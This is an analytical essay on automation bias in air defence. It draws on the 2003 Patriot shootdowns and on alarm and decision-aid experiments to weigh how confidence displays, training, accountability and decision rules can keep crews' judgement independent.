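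The vehicle experiments offer some support for showing the evidence. Students who could see the Recommender's calculations made correct decisions faster, and in Tatasciore and colleagues' pooled analysis of the group's work, more transparency improved accuracy and cut decision time. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that in most studies transparency either shortened decisions or left their length unchanged. But faster decisions don't show that the students had read the evidence. Students in the 2024 experiment also became more inclined to agree with the Recommender, and agreeing is quicker than checking.

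A crew doesn't need to read most of the evidence during that minute. Engineers can work out years in advance which sensors share a fault, and the crew can learn at the start of its watch which satellites and radar aircraft are covering the area. Once a track appears, the only new evidence is the list of units that have detected it. The TADMUS prototype made a similar separation, with the modules for quick decisions at the top and the evidence panel below, and the officers used it accordingly.

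The evidence can also be as short as the verdict. "Two Patriots, nothing else" has as many words as "Confirmed by two units", and it gives the crew a reason to ask about other sensors. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have used a line such as "Descending aircraft can match this; label may change". The British board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, so taking several seconds to read that line might have been worthwhile.

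The designer could also choose between showing the verdict and showing the evidence based on how independent the sensors are. If an infrared satellite and a radar both report a missile and their errors are independent, the chance that it is real is above 99% in the worked example, so a plain verdict will rarely mislead anyone. When two radars of the same type agree, the crew should see the evidence. The hard case is when two similar radars agree with only seconds left. The crew will then fall back on its rules, so whoever writes them has to decide beforehand whether two Patriots count as confirmation.

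## Should a check say how sure it is?

"Missile, 30%" takes no longer to read than "Missile, confirmed", and it would have been the accurate label in the earlier example, where two similar radars agreed but shared half their false alarms. A crew with seconds left can't weigh a list of evidence, but it could perhaps treat a 30% warning differently from a 99% one. In psychologists' tests, people mostly do this. Getting the percentage right is the harder problem.

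### Alarms with more than two states

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. A likelihood alarm has at least one level in between, such as amber for a possible fault and red for a probable one, so it needs at least two thresholds instead of one. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) proposed the idea in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. Their participants did a tracking task while watching four numbers for a "signal", and a simulated monitor told them how likely a signal was. The graded alerts helped them divide their attention and did not necessarily add to their workload. The evidence was thin, though, because only four people took part and the benefit appeared only when they were busy (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014).

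Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger test with 60 people, who supervised quality control in a simulated chemical plant while calculating orders for supplies. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty, and the alarm system flagged 68, only about 29 of them correctly. One version gave a red alarm for all 68. The other gave 16 red alarms, 14 of them correct, and 52 amber warnings, about 15 of them correct.

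Some participants had no way to check an alert. Those with the plain alarm acted on about two-thirds of its alerts, more or less at random. Those with the graded alarm acted on 99% of the red alerts and 31% of the amber ones, and made fewer mistakes. Other participants could look at a container's raw data before deciding. With the plain alarm, they checked 92% of the alerts. With the graded alarm, they checked 92% of the amber alerts but only 37% of the red ones, and accepted the other 63% of red alerts without checking.

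Grading concentrated people's doubt on the amber alerts and largely removed it from the red ones, without making them more doubtful overall. This freed time for the ordering task. That is a good trade-off while red alerts are right seven times in eight, but people will also question a false red alert less than they would a false plain alarm.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk split the 52 weaker warnings further, into 18 that were true half the time and 34 that were true 18% of the time. The 44 participants worked with two, three or four levels, counting green as a level. Those with four levels acted on all the red alarms, 12 of the 18 middle warnings and one of the 34 weakest. They made the fewest wrong decisions. Nearly all the improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs, while the number of missed faults did not change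 significantly. In air defence, an unnecessary repair would be like firing at something harmless.

The researchers suspected that people had reduced the four levels to two by treating the weakest warning as green. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this by adding a plain alarm with a stricter threshold. Only the strict alarm and the four-level one did better than the usual, easily triggered alarm at helping people and machine together tell true alerts from false. The strict alarm also led to the fewest missed faults, although by design it stayed silent for more of them. People probably believed it because it was usually right. A designer can therefore get much of the benefit of grading from a stricter threshold, but operators then don't see the weaker warnings, to which they might have had something to add.

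Other results are mixed. *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) found that people with graded alarms responded less often overall but picked out the true alarms better, especially under a heavy workload. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, 2015) found no benefit once checking an alert took more effort. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found that three alert levels helped student pilots no more than two did. Wiczorek and Manzey object that those levels represented distances between aircraft rather than degrees of certainty.

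### Checking the bad alarms and believing the good ones

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, asked how people respond when they know how often an alarm is right. They ran four experiments with 256 people in the same simulated plant. In every group, the alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The groups differed only in the share of containers that were faulty, from roughly 5% to 82%, which moved the share of true alarms from 10% to 90%. Participants became familiar with the alarm over 100 practice trials, and then the experimenters told them its exact record.

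When nobody could check the alarms, people acted on them roughly as often as they were true. By the second half of the experiment, the group whose alarms were true 10% of the time acted on about 16% of them, and the groups whose alarms were true 70% and 90% of the time acted on nearly all of them.

In the second experiment, participants could check an alarm against perfect data, which took them away from their other task for about eight seconds. People checked most alarms in every group where 70% or fewer of the alarms were true, including the group where only 10% were. Checking dropped sharply only in the group where 90% were true. The researchers had expected the most checking at 50%, where an alarm leaves the most uncertainty.

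After an alarm, the group with the least reliable alarms made the right decision 98% of the time, compared with 82% in the 70% group and 87% in the 90% group. Someone in the 90% group who obeyed every alarm would have been right 90% of the time. People with the least reliable alarms made better decisions because they had good reason to doubt the alarms and so checked for themselves.

The habit persisted when the researchers lengthened each check to about 14 seconds, but weakened when they added a third task. People then acted directly on most alarms at 70% and ignored most at 10%. So a crew under attack might check only the warnings in the middle of the range, however easy the check is.

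The experiment fined both mistakes equally, but people did not treat them equally. They accepted a one-in-ten chance of repairing a good container when the figure was 90%, but not a one-in-ten chance of letting a faulty one through when it was 10%. Manzey and colleagues suggest that wrongly obeying a machine may feel more forgivable than wrongly ignoring it. If air-defence crews share this feeling, they will fire on a high figure beside a warning more readily than they will hold fire on a low one.

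The paper recommends automating the response wherever alarms are true more than half the time and nobody can check them. That advice is sound only if responding to a false alarm does about as much harm as ignoring a true one. If missile warnings were true 60% of the time, following it would mean firing automatically at something harmless in four of every ten warnings.

### Rifles that ask who is there

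The experiments closest to air defence concern identification aids for infantry. A soldier's rifle sends a signal, and a device on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. As with IFF, a target that doesn't reply is only "unknown".

In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009), twenty-four participants decided whether to shoot at figures in a simulation, with and without an automated identification aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told only half the participants how reliable it was.

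The study measured reliance by response bias, which is how much evidence a person needs before shooting. Suppose the target is an enemy four out of five times when the aid shows "unknown", and that shooting a friend is as bad as failing to shoot an enemy. A soldier should then shoot unless what he sees favours a friend by more than four to one. If "unknown" means an enemy only half the time, he should shoot only if what he sees favours an enemy. A soldier who relies on the aid correctly will adjust how much evidence he needs by the right amount as the aid's reliability changes.

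Participants who knew the aid's reliability shifted more appropriately than those who did not. But belief in the aid's reliability did not correlate with reliance on it, whereas trust correlated with both belief and reliance. The study had 24 participants, so this is only suggestive. Telling soldiers a figure may change what they say about the aid more than what they do.

People who are told an aid's reliability only once, before the task, also have to remember it. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, put it on the display. They compared a pie chart with a patterned patch called a random mesh, and placed the reliability either within the symbol for the target's identity or apart from it. In simulated combat, people relied on the aid more appropriately when the two were together, and told friend from enemy better with the mesh than with the pie chart. When participants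 saw only brief still scenes, the difference in telling friend from enemy appeared only at the lower reliability levels. A reliability figure in a corner of the screen or in a manual is likely to have less effect than one inside the symbol.

A single reliability figure for the whole system still can't help an operator decide which of its warnings to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, returned to the problem of ice on the wing or the tail. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with a decision aid. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others saw a continually updated display of its confidence in its current diagnosis.

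The pilots who were shown the aid's updated confidence stalled less often, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy better. Of the experiments on stated certainty, this is the most encouraging for operator doubt, because the participants were professionals and the information helped them change their minds. However, they could see from the aircraft's behaviour within seconds that a recovery was failing, and a missile crew can't test a launch that way.

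### How good could the pair be?

Even a helpful display may leave most of its possible benefit unused. To find out how much, Bartlett and McCarley measured people using an aid against a statistical benchmark, the best performance anyone could reach by combining the aid's information with their own.

Their participants judged whether pictures of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. The benchmark comes from the formula given earlier for the combined sensitivity, *d′*, of two independent detectors. The aid has a *d′* of about 2.95, if both colours are equally common and it favours neither. A hypothetical person who is right 80% of the time alone has a *d′* of about 1.68. Together, the person and the aid could reach a *d′* of about 3.4, or roughly 95.5% correct.

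To get there, the person has to overrule the aid only when the dots look clearly wrong and the aid is unsure. Always obeying the aid gives 93%. Tossing a coin whenever the two disagree gives 86.5%, which is worse than having no person there. Overruling the aid can therefore improve the result only slightly, but can worsen it much more.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, found that people using an automated aid fell well short of the best possible performance. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task* (2019), they tried to close the gap with better displays. Along with its verdict, the aid showed the strength of the signal as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In the last experiment, it expressed its confidence in words, with or without a spatial scale. Performance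 was similar with every format and matched some of the least efficient ways of combining two opinions.

These results don't contradict Neyedli's, since one format can be better than another while both remain far from ideal. But the results count against the idea that a good display is enough to make people use a machine's certainty properly.

Research on AI systems has found much the same. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people predicted others' incomes with a model's help. Showing the model's confidence led people to follow it more when its confidence was higher, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. The researchers thought that people may have known too little themselves to correct the model where it was weak. An operator who has only the same radar track as the computer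 likewise has little basis for correcting it.

Expressing doubt in words can work a little better, at least with chatbots. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with a simulated AI search engine. When its answers opened with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with the system less and got more questions right. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of chatbot answers, and that longer explanations raised their confidence without improving the answers. Adjusting the wording to match the model's own confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy.

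Giving people feedback on how much they trust an aid may not help either. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports that feedback meant to match people's trust to the aid's ability did not help them use its advice more accurately.

### Where the number comes from

A confidence figure is calibrated if about 70% of the warnings marked 70% turn out to be true. Engineers establish this by testing, but the mixture of threats and harmless objects in the field may be quite different from the mixture in the test.

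Take the check from the earlier example, with its likelihood ratio of 990, and suppose that half the objects in its tests were missiles:

tests: 1/1 × 990 = 990, or 99.9% true; 2003 traffic: 9/41,000 × 990 = 0.22, or 18% true

The check is the same in Iraq as on the test range, but a display that showed the test-range figure of "99.9%" in Iraq would have been wrong about four warnings in five. Such a precise figure would also have made the error more convincing.

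Testers have good reason to use many threats, because a realistic test would take thousands of flights to produce a single missile. The psychologists Wiczorek and Manzey also used many, making 30% of their containers faulty, and they acknowledge that real hazards are much rarer. Their red alarm was right 14 times out of 16, but with the same error rates in the traffic of 2003, it would have been right about once in 280 times. Their participants accepted most red alarms without checking, so in that traffic nearly all the alarms they accepted would have been false.

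The four chemical-plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues reproduced this problem in the laboratory. The alarm had the same error rates throughout, but 10% of its warnings were true in one group and 90% in another. Participants learnt the right figure for their own group, whereas a battery's crew may not be told when its traffic changes, and real missiles are too rare for the crew to work it out from experience.

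One solution is for the check to report a likelihood ratio, which leaves out the base rate. The ratio depends only on the error rates, so a change in traffic doesn't affect it. But the error rates still have to hold in the field, and the crew has to supply the prior odds and multiply them by the ratio. Bartlett and McCarley's participants did no better with a likelihood ratio than with the other formats, even though their task was easy because a ratio above 1 simply favoured one colour. A tired lieutenant who reads "990 to 1" will probably take it as near certainty.

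The software could do the multiplication instead, using the higher command's estimate of current traffic. Someone would then have to keep the estimate up to date, and it would be most wrong at the start of a surprise attack. With the 2003 figure still loaded, the display would mark warnings as 18% likely to be real when nearly all of them were. Showing both figures ("18% in normal traffic, 99.9% in a mass attack") would at least make the assumption about traffic visible. The crew would have to decide which situation it was in, but it could ask other people about that.

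A percentage also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A check can report 50% because two strong reports contradict each other or because it has no reports at all. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory on identifying distant targets, addresses this by separating several kinds of doubt. These include vague evidence, evidence that may belong to a different object, conflicting sources, and the possibility that the object's type is missing from the system's list.

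The transferable belief model lets a computer commit part of its belief to "missile", part to "aircraft" and leave the rest uncommitted. In an invented example, the split might be 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 after two conflicting reports, and 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 after hardly any reports. Dividing the uncommitted part equally gives a 50% probability of a missile in both cases, even though the first crew needs to find out which report is wrong and the second needs more information. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* argues that an automated system must convey its uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to its user, but it doesn't establish that people under pressure can use three numbers better than one.

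### A number, a grade, a count or a limit

Stating confidence as a number is the best choice where the mix of objects is stable and there are enough outcomes to keep checking the number, as in a factory. Air defence meets neither condition. A number could still help the people who write the rules, since they have time to ask what mix of air traffic it assumes.

A coarse grade implies less precision than a number, and people respond to it readily, perhaps too readily, judging by the unchecked red alarms. But a grade is a number divided into bands, so a "high" based on predictive value becomes wrong when the base rate changes, just as the number does. If crews see grades, the top one should be hard to reach and depend on something that doesn't change with the traffic.

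A check could report the number of independent sources. "Two kinds of sensor" is as true in quiet skies as in a mass attack, and a crew can understand it without arithmetic. The check has to count kinds of sensor, not reports, or the two Patriot batteries of 2 April 2003 would count as two sources. The number doesn't show how good each source is, and one excellent sensor may be worth more than two poor ones. The base rate still matters to the decision, but the check avoids making a false claim about it.

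A check could instead state plainly what it cannot detect, which gives the crew a reason for doubt rather than a level of confidence. The line suggested earlier for the Tornado crew, that a descending aircraft can match an anti-radiation missile, would have been true throughout the 2003 war, whatever the traffic. None of the experiments above tested a message like this, though Skitka's students relied on their aid despite a general caution that it could be wrong. A specific limit may work better, but crews will soon stop reading it if it appears beside every track. The software already has the height and descent of each track, so it could show the message only when an object is descending as a returning aircraft would.

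## Can training and the order of work keep judgement independent?

A message about what a check can't detect helps only if the crew is willing to act on it. Crews have to learn that willingness before a warning comes, and how they divide the work can protect or weaken it.

### Practising with a machine that fails

The Berlin group that ran the life-support experiments has tested whether people trust an aid more sensibly after seeing it fail. In its first training experiment, the aid gave some trainees wrong diagnoses during practice, while the experimenters only told the others that it might. The trainees who had received wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, but they did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent.

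*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* then tested the opposite kind of failure. The experimenters taught engineering students to find and repair faults by hand in a four-hour session, then introduced the aid in a second session. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. For about half of them, it also failed to report two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenters made sure these students noticed. The 23 students included in the analysis then used the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the 10th and 13th faults and misdiagnosed the last.

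Students who had met missed faults in practice requested about 19 readings a minute while the aid was silent, against 14 for students who had only received the warning. When the aid missed its first fault in the test, 18% of the first group overlooked it too, compared with 80% of the second. The groups were tiny, and the percentages fit 2 people out of 11 and 8 out of 10. By the second miss the groups were almost level, presumably because the warned students had learned from the first. Learning this way is harmless in a simulator, but in air defence the first failure may kill somebody.

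The practice did not help students resist the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of them followed it, in almost equal proportions in the two groups. Those who resisted it had opened 89% of the relevant readings during earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. About a fifth of those who followed it had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

So the benefit was specific to the kind of failure the students had practised. A Patriot crew that trains with missiles the software fails to report may watch the raw radar picture more closely but still accept a false missile symbol. To prepare a crew for false warnings, instructors have to include them in training. They probably have to include several kinds, because a crew needs to ask different questions about an aircraft that looks like an anti-radiation missile than about a ghost track that two batteries report.

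Instructors can also teach people about the bias directly. In her experiment with 144 students, Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group that they must. She taught a third group that people tend to rely too much on such aids, described the two kinds of error this causes, and told them to check every instruction. The aid gave six wrong instructions. The first group followed 3.84 of them on average, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction, which made no difference.

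Even the best-taught group followed more than four in ten wrong instructions, and the teaching had no effect on events the aid failed to announce. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is consistent with that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", but a short lesson is still worthwhile if it cuts the number of wrong instructions people follow by a third. However, she tested people almost immediately after the lesson, and a crew may need to remember it for months.

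### Patriot training after 2003

The Army changed its training in the direction these experiments suggest. Instructors taught crews to query the system and added situations like the 2003 shootdowns to the curriculum. According to Hawley, however, the Army did not lengthen the training substantially and mostly added the new material to old courses. He reported in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software, particularly when a test departed from its script and operators met something they had not trained for. We would expect this from Bahner and colleagues' results if practice transfers poorly from one kind of failure to another.

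Hawley's judgement is the only published one, and he gave no count of the errors. Testers also try to provoke failures, so errors in tests don't show how often crews would make them in the field. But the Pentagon's head of operational testing also thought the crews underprepared, saying after one test around 2010 that Patriot had come to need more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

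Hawley's team and the Army's air defence school had tried a different kind of course, with separate training equipment, experienced operators as instructors, and deliberate practice (repeated work on difficult tasks with feedback). Hawley described the trial in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) and called the results positive, without giving figures. Afterwards, units could get the equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which he thought mattered more.

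Personnel policy limits what any training course can achieve. Hawley estimates that an operator needs several years of full-time work to become competent, and the Army usually moves people to another job sooner. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional study, draws the same lesson from the Tornado loss for crews of NASAMS, a highly automated air-defence system that Australia is introducing. It suggests letting crews specialise for longer, as the army's aviators do.

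### One kind of machine, two services

If training and habits matter as much as equipment, two services with similar equipment should use it differently. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis on this basis. Both systems can identify tracks, recommend targets or fire on their own, and a person can stop an automatic engagement in either one.

The Army's guidance in 2002 made automatic firing the default for Patriot. The Navy left more to people on Aegis ships, where several qualified officers and sailors take part in identifying a track and can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Navy instructors also taught that the equipment fails, and a 1991 training manual warned that IFF might well be malfunctioning when a contact didn't answer.

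Kahn and colleagues don't conclude that the Navy's approach is safe. On their reading of the Vincennes shootdown, Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian and climbing, but the crew did not take this in. They also point out that in some of the Patriot incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode, so a person approved the mistaken engagement. Taking a battery out of automatic mode is therefore not enough to make its operators think independently.

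The comparison shows that crews with similar machines can have very different habits, so automation alone does not determine how much operators doubt. It can't show which service's habits cause fewer mistakes, because the Navy's crews are larger and work at sea, and Patriot's main targets in 2003 were ballistic missiles, which leave little time for discussion. Nobody has published how many doubtful tracks either service's crews have handled, so the two shootdowns by Patriot and one by Aegis don't give error rates.

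A month after Kahn and colleagues published, the Gettysburg shootdown tested the Navy's approach again. The 1991 manual had described the crew's problem almost exactly, an IFF set that might not be working. It advised getting as many aircraft as possible to look at the silent contact. But if time was short, the crew "must assume that the contact is an enemy". The Navy had taught its sailors to doubt the set's silence, then to drop that doubt when they were in a hurry. Nobody has reported whether Gettysburg's crew knew this advice, but under such a rule a crew short of time could fire on an aircraft because an IFF set was broken.

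### Judging before the machine answers

After the 2003 war, the Army stopped keeping Patriot launchers on standby and instead adopted a control called Weapon Safe, which prevents the system from engaging a track until an operator explicitly consents. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, the tactical director was caught out because preparing the launchers was enough to fire them, and Weapon Safe would have removed that danger.

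Weapon Safe changes who acts last, but the operator still sees "ballistic missile" before forming a view. In a different design, the operator judges the track from its raw data before seeing the machine's classification.

In a related design, the computer critiques the operator's work. Guerlain and colleagues tested such a critic in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999) with technologists who identify antibodies in blood samples. The technologists did the work themselves, and the computer flagged steps that looked wrong. They made fewer mistakes with the critic switched on. In a Patriot cabin, an operator might mark a track as a missile and the computer might display "Descending aircraft can match this."

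The critic has a weakness that the Gettysburg crew would recognise. When it doesn't object, the operator may take that as approval, although the critic may be unable to detect the error. A critic that used Patriot's own criteria would not have objected to the Tornado's classification.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues asked participants to judge whether defendants were guilty, with support from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Wrong support reduced accuracy more when participants received it before making their own judgement than when they received it afterwards.

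In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared several ways of making people think before they accept advice. In a task about choosing healthier meals, they had some participants decide before seeing an AI's suggestion, made others wait for it, and let others see it only on request. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing people an explanation did. People disliked the most effective designs the most, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy hard thinking. The participants were not deciding under threat of attack, and no experiment of this kind has used air-defence crews.

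In the earlier worked example, an operator stops about 10 of the 20 false warnings on which two similar radars agree, but only about 2 if their agreement sways her. Her rejection is equally strong evidence in both cases, because she is ten times as likely to reject a false warning as a real one. It cuts the chance of a real missile from 30% to about 4%. So with these figures, if she judged before seeing the machine's answer, she would object more often, but her objections would be no more reliable. Judging first would also leave a record of her own judgement, which the inquiries into the F/A-18 shootdown lacked.

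Judging first protects the operator from being swayed by the computer, but it does not give her new evidence. She still needs information the computer didn't use, such as the flight schedule, or she can make the same mistake on her own.

It also takes time, since she has to work through the data on every track she judges. Crews who found this tiresome would probably click any answer to reach the classification. Judging first could also make crews cling to a wrong first impression when the machine is right, as experienced Navy officers did when new information didn't fit their idea of an aircraft. In a mass attack, the delay alone could be fatal. Hawley accepts that many incoming missiles could overwhelm people who supervise the machine too closely.

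A battery could avoid much of this drawback by having operators judge first only on routine traffic. In quiet hours, they could classify ordinary aircraft from the raw data, then compare their answers with the computer's and with the flight schedule. Nobody would have to fire. The exercise would also address two problems Hawley describes. Operators lose basic skills when the machine does the work, and they find it hard to stay alert through what an Army general called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The exercise would not cover real missiles or ghost tracks, so crews would still need the simulator for those.

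### Answering for the decision

Another approach is to make people answerable for what they decide. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Accountability had no measurable effect on the professional pilots in Mosier and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because they already felt so responsible that an experimenter could add little. The same may be true of soldiers with live missiles.

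*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* tests a task closer to air defence. 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but not if they were accountable for their performance. But an aid that is wrong two times in five gives people frequent reasons to doubt it, so accountability may help less with a check that is wrong once in several months.

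Independent judgement depends heavily on what people have to answer for. An officer who expects a reprimand for shooting down a friendly aircraft, but none for letting a missile through, has a reason to hold fire on every track. That raises his threshold for firing without making him any better at telling missiles from aircraft. If he expected a reprimand only for letting a missile through, he would fire too readily. An officer who has to explain which evidence he looked at has a reason to look at it, whether or not he fires. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the board that wanted to reprimand the tactical director judged him for failing to stop the engagement, when the outcome was already known.

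An Aegis ship has plenty of people to provide a second check, but Skitka's pairs were no better than individuals at rejecting the aid's wrong instructions or catching events it missed. A parallel study at NASA found that pilots flying in pairs also made such errors, although it had no solo pilots for comparison. Skitka's co-pilots saw each instruction at the same moment as their partners and could not press the buttons themselves.

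A second operator might help more if she judged the track before hearing the first operator's opinion or seeing the machine's result. Suppose each operator rejects half of the false warnings and 5% of the real ones, their errors are independent, and either can stop a launch. Together they would reject 75% of the false warnings, which would raise the chance that an accepted warning is real from 45% with one operator to about 61%. They would also reject nearly 10% of the real ones, so the battery would let through almost twice as many missiles as with one operator. Two people trained on the same drills in the same course would probably share many of their errors, so the real gain would be smaller. No experiment has tested this arrangement on a missile crew.

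### What fits into a minute

The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove puts the time from the computer's classification to the aircraft's destruction at three minutes. The American officers who dismissed the false attack warning of 1979 took about six minutes. Nobody has tested these measures against each other under fixed time limits, so the table is a judgement based on how many steps each one adds after the warning.

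| Measure | Decision it fits | Work needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with false warnings | One minute | Crews meet each known kind of false warning in a simulator |
| Lesson on automation bias | One minute | Instructors teach it and repeat it |
| Consent before launch | One minute | The Army builds it into the software |
| Agreed reasons to hold fire | One minute | Staff write them and crews rehearse them |
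| Critic with a one-line objection | One minute | Engineers list the system's known mistakes |
| Second operator judging separately | Several minutes | The screen hides the classification from her |
| Judging first from raw data | Several minutes | Operators keep up their manual skills |
| Explaining which evidence was used | Longer, usually afterwards | The system records what operators looked at |
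| Judging routine traffic by hand | Longer, in quiet hours | The battery receives flight schedules |
| Longer postings | Years | The Army changes its personnel rules |

Most of the measures that fit into a minute depend on work done before the warning. That includes the decision about when to wait. Waiting makes sense if

chance the warning is false × chance that waiting exposes it × harm of shooting down a friend

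is greater than

chance the warning is real × loss in the chance of stopping the missile × harm the missile would do.

Suppose two similar radars agree, but the chance that the missile is real is only 30%. Suppose also, with invented figures, that waiting ten seconds would expose half of the false warnings but cut the chance of stopping a real missile by 20 percentage points. Waiting would then reduce the expected harm by 0.35 times the harm of shooting down a friend, and increase it by 0.06 times the harm the missile would do. The crew should wait unless the missile would do at least about six times as much harm as shooting down a friend. If two independent sensors agree and the chance of a real missile is 99.5%, the crew should fire at once unless shooting down a friend would be at least about 80 times as bad as letting the missile hit.

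A lieutenant can't work that out while a missile is approaching, but staff officers can do it in advance for each pair of sensors and each kind of traffic. They can then give the crew a short rule, such as "If only Patriots hold the track and impact is more than 40 seconds away, wait ten seconds and check whether the label changes." The time limit has to be based on the interceptor's speed and the site's layout. A rehearsed rule also permits an officer to hesitate, which the training of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not.

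The rule could list other reasons to wait, such as a nearby aircraft on the same path that has answered IFF. ZG710 was flying as one of a pair, and The Cove reports that the other Tornado's IFF was working. It argues that a crew that had known about the pair would have been more likely to override the classification.

Some of The Cove's other lessons would prevent the dilemma. Commanders can match the computer's threat criteria to the missiles the enemy is known to have, instead of every type in the world. Aircrew can make sure before take-off that their IFF answers a real query. The Tornado's checks did not require this, and the RAF changed them almost immediately. Commanders can also tighten the rules for a battery that has lost contact with its headquarters. The battery that shot down the Tornado had lost contact but still had permission to fire at anything it identified as hostile.
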